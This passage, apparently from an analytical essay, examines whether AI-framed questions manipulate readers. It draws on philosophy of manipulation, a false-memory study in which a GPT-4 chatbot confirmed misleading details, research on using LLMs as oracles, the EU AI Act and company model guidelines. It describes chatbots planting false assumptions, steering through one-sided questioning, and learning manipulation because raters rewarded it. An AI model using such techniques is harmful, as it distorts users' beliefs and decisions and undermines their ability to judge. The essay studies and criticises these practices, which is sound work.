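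A third account, which goes back to the philosopher Joel Rudinow (1978), defines manipulation as deceiving people or playing on their weaknesses. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) groups the weaknesses that a chatbot might exploit into emotions, social norms, and limits of attention and processing. The false assumption exploits limited attention, because a reader who is working out why something happened may not ask whether it happened at all. But the hint may also exploit a weakness, since people are lenient towards objections they think are their own.

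| Account of manipulation | Open question | Hint | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Partly, because the verdict is hidden | Yes, if readers are unlikely to notice it |
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Only on a version like Renzo's |
| Exploiting a weakness | No | Possibly | Yes |

Claudia Mills, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, defines manipulators as people who knowingly disguise bad reasons as good ones. This separates the hint from the false assumption more clearly, because the hint gives a good reason and so isn't manipulative. But a chatbot that asks the question about cameras may not know that its facts are wrong, in which case Mills's definition wouldn't cover it. Michael Klenk's account requires only negligence, which means influencing people without regard for whether the method shows them real reasons. That could apply to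 a company that rewards its chatbot for users' approval and never checks whether the chatbot's wording helps them judge.

### How questions can steer people

Readers can reject a false statement by saying no, but "no" isn't a natural answer to "Why did crashes fall only on the roads with cameras?" Even "I don't know" leaves unchallenged the assumption that crashes fell only there. Readers also draw the conclusion themselves, so the AI makes no open claim for them to be suspicious of. If people judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own, as Mercier and Sperber argue, they may check a conclusion less carefully when a question leads them to it than when the AI states it.

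People can feel freer to choose without becoming harder to mislead. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing exercises, contrastive explanations gave people a greater sense of choice than ordinary explanations did, but protected them no better from the AI's wrong suggestions. The experiment tested explanations rather than questions, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of questions.

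A system can also steer people even if each question it asks is fair. Suppose someone reads 20 weak arguments about a new law, ten for it and ten against it. The reader spots the flaw in four out of ten without help and in seven out of ten when the AI asks a question that hints at it. If the AI asks only about the arguments against the law, the reader will accept three weak arguments against it and six for it. The reader still catches 11 flaws instead of eight, so the system would look successful in an experiment that measured only how many flaws people caught. To notice the bias, the reader would have to think about the questions the AI didn't ask.

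### False memories of a robbery

Research on memory provides the best evidence that an AI's questions can plant false information. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. A few minutes later, three of the four groups answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of them misleading. One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

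One group answered the questions in an online survey, and a second answered them from a chatbot with a fixed script. A third group talked to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to respond to each answer. If someone said yes to the question about the security camera, this chatbot told them they were right and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. The fourth group answered no questions at this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all took it again a week later.

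| Group (50 people each) | False details reported the same day | False details reported a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that gave feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are average shares of the five false details. The paper sometimes describes the 36.4% as a share of users, but the figure means that people in that group reported an average of 1.82 of the five false details.

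Misleading questions alone doubled the number of false details that people reported. Asking the questions through a chatbot instead of a survey made no significant difference. Feedback that confirmed the false details raised the number further, but this increase was only about 1.9 standard errors. The experiment therefore supports the worry about leading questions, but it doesn't show that they are more dangerous in a chatbot than in a survey.

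No group read the false details in plain statements, so the results can't show whether questions mislead people more than statements do. The group that answered no questions also had less to do than the others. It would have been fairer to give that group 25 questions without false assumptions.

Chan and colleagues emphasise that the false memories from the chatbot with feedback lasted a week. But over that week, the number of false details reported by the group that had answered no questions almost doubled, so the gap between these two groups shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points. The first memory test may have caused that increase by asking about the false details, such as whether one of the robbers had a tattoo. If so, even a question that doesn't assume a false detail is true can suggest it to people.

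The paper also reports that misleading questions increased people's confidence in their false memories. However, anyone who reported a false detail should have scored at least 1 on the confidence scale, and three of the four groups averaged less than 1. The averages therefore seem to include zeros for people with no false memories, so the average confidence score would rise whenever more people had false memories.

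Some participants may also have believed the chatbot without forming a false memory. When one person doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot, which the researchers had introduced as a police chatbot, replied that this didn't match "the records we have". The person later reported a tattoo, possibly only because they trusted the records, but the chatbot misled them even if they had no false memory of one.

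Danry and colleagues cite this experiment when they warn that AI-framed questioning could link a deceptive system more closely to the user's own thinking and make the deception harder to detect. They also warn that misleading questions could create false memories. These risks are plausible but untested, since they tested only deceptive explanations, not deceptive questions.

As with deceptive explanations, the risk probably depends on what readers can check. The participants couldn't watch the robbery again, but someone asked a misleading question about an argument's logic can reread the argument. A false assumption about crash figures is harder to catch because the question gives readers no reason to look up the figures.

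### The case for framing that helps

Any way of presenting an argument will affect readers. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how choices are presented, make the same point about other decisions. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and even a surgeon who gives both has to put one first. If no presentation is neutral, choosing the most helpful one seems reasonable.

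Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but someone on the way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival out of the door. Likewise, an AI has to present an argument somehow, but it doesn't have to use a leading question such as "Why did crashes fall only where there were cameras?"

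Training a skill is easier to justify than steering a choice. In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with "boosts", which build people's competence to decide for themselves. Under their test, an intervention was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour when it ends, and probably a boost if the improvement lasts. Boosts need people's cooperation, which makes them hard to use in secret.

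Nobody seems to have checked whether AI-framed questioning still helps people spot more flaws after the questions stop. Related results are mixed. Contrastive explanations left people with some skill right after practice, but the questioning chatbot that Jaidka and colleagues tested left its users worse off a week later.

The open question, "Does the conclusion follow?", might be the better boost, even if the hint, "Could crashes have fallen for some other reason?", helps more at the time. Anyone can learn to ask the open question about other arguments. Readers learn a general lesson from the hint only if they recognise the same mistake when the subject is vitamins or exam results.

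A good outcome doesn't by itself make a method acceptable. The encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves the student's ability to reflect critically. The class may well increase the student's autonomy overall, but it would still have been better to persuade the student openly. Similarly, an AI that uses hints could tell users that it does so and why.

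### Personal decisions

People often ask chatbots for verdicts on personal decisions, such as whether to quit a job or leave a partner. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, call this using an LLM as an oracle. They contrast it with asking for help thinking, for instance by requesting other perspectives or a way to approach a decision. They analysed about 68,000 prompts from public collections and 140,000 that 52 people donated from their chat histories.

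In the donated histories, the share of personal questions that asked for such verdicts rose over time. The donors underestimated how often they asked for them, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis. In data from another study, which had 1,015 participants, people who had talked to sycophantic or biased models used LLMs as oracles more.

People who ask for a verdict don't necessarily follow it, and Cheng and colleagues didn't measure whether the donors' decisions got worse. The 52 people who shared their chat histories may also be unusual, and their unhappiness may have depended partly on how the analysis described their behaviour. Still, the findings suggest that people sometimes rely on AI in ways they wouldn't choose if they were aware of them.

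Real oracles could help people without being right. Similarly, a coin toss can show people what they want, because they notice whether the result pleases or disappoints them. Cheng and colleagues argue that a chatbot's confident, specific answer gives people less opportunity to find out what they want in this way. An open question such as "What would you miss if you left?" may give them more. But leading questions are especially hard to resist in personal matters, because there may be no facts to check them against. A chatbot that asks "What keeps you in a job that makes you unhappy?" assumes that the job makes the user unhappy, though the user may have said so only once, after a bad day.

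### Objections to helpful framing

If a user asks whether an argument is sound and the AI replies with a question, the user hasn't received what they asked for. If the AI has a verdict and withholds it for the user's own good, it is being paternalistic, even if the user learns something. A patient who asks a surgeon about the risk of dying would be right to object to the reply "What do you think the risk is?" Designers can partly meet this objection by having the AI give its verdict whenever the user asks for it, although many users will then skip the AI's question.

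Friction also raises a problem because people have limited time, and delegating a task can be a sensible use of it. A manager who has to read 40 proposals by noon may want a list of the bad arguments rather than practice in finding them. Not everyone who uses Microsoft's or OpenAI's products does so to learn logic. Making questions optional would respect users' choice to delegate.

The most difficult objection is about who decides what counts as a flaw. Logic usually gives a clear answer for deductive arguments, but most political arguments aren't deductive, and whether they are flawed often depends on disputed facts or values. For example, some people argue that allowing assisted dying for terminally ill people would lead to wider eligibility later. That is a fallacy if there is no reason to expect wider eligibility, but it is a serious argument if there is evidence for it. An AI that asks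 "Does one change really lead to the next?" casts doubt on the argument, and so takes a side without stating a position.

A human teacher can be biased in the same way but has far fewer students. Cheng and colleagues say more than a billion people use conversational AI each month, and warn that reliance on a few systems could make people's judgements more alike and give the companies that make those systems more influence. Developers could test for bias by writing the same kind of weak argument for opposite sides of an issue and counting how often the AI questions each one. A large difference would need explaining, though equal counts wouldn't prove that the questions were fair.

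### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, but after amendments from the European Parliament, the final text also covers manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission explained the ban in guidelines published in February 2025. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

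- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

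The EU's ban on manipulative AI can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because people rate it higher during training when it uses them. False information that a chatbot produces incidentally may fall outside the ban, especially if the company has warned users and taken precautions. The Commission also notes that under EU consumer law, even accurate information can be misleading because of how a company presents it.

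The question about speed cameras might count as a deceptive technique, but it would almost certainly not cause significant harm. A health chatbot that asked "Now that your blood pressure is normal, why stay on the tablets?" would be a stronger case if the patient's blood pressure was still high, because a patient who stopped the treatment could have a stroke. Wording alone therefore can't determine which of the three questions are legal under this law, since the same kind of false assumption can be legal in one setting and illegal in another.

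The guidelines explicitly cover effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but the harms they describe are mainly physical, psychological and financial. A chatbot that slightly weakened millions of people's ability to judge arguments might never harm any one person in a way that a regulator could identify.

The maximum fine for violating the bans is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the Commission wants the bans read narrowly. They took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

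### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both cover influence that would not be harmful enough to fall under the EU's ban. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda. The Spec counts psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering, and aims to help users make their own best decisions. The rule against selective emphasis would cover a model that questioned only one side's arguments because it favoured the other.

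Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, focuses more on the method of influence. Claude may use evidence, sound arguments and relevant appeals to emotion, but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or get around people's reason. The constitution also treats misleading implications as a form of deception, which would cover a question that Claude knew rested on a false assumption. It counts influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. AI-framed questioning could pass that test if Claude were comfortable explaining that it had already found a flaw.

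Under the constitution, Claude should also encourage independent thinking, but it can accept reliance that users would endorse on reflection. The manager with 40 proposals would probably endorse getting a list. The donors who were unhappy with their chat histories might not endorse some of their requests for verdicts.

| | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
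|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Does the technique distort decisions and risk significant harm? | Does the model steer users towards its own agenda? | Does the influence work through people's reason, and could Claude disclose it? |
| Must the influence be harmful? | Yes | No | No |
| Honest mistake in a question | Usually outside the ban if the company took precautions | An error, not an agenda | An error, not deception |
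| Who enforces it | Public authorities | OpenAI | Anthropic |

None of these tests measures whether people get better or worse at telling flawed arguments from sound ones, so a feature can pass them all and still make people worse at it. The coloured highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested were visible, had no hidden purpose and were meant to make a model's answers easier to check, yet students who saw them caught fewer of the wrong answers.
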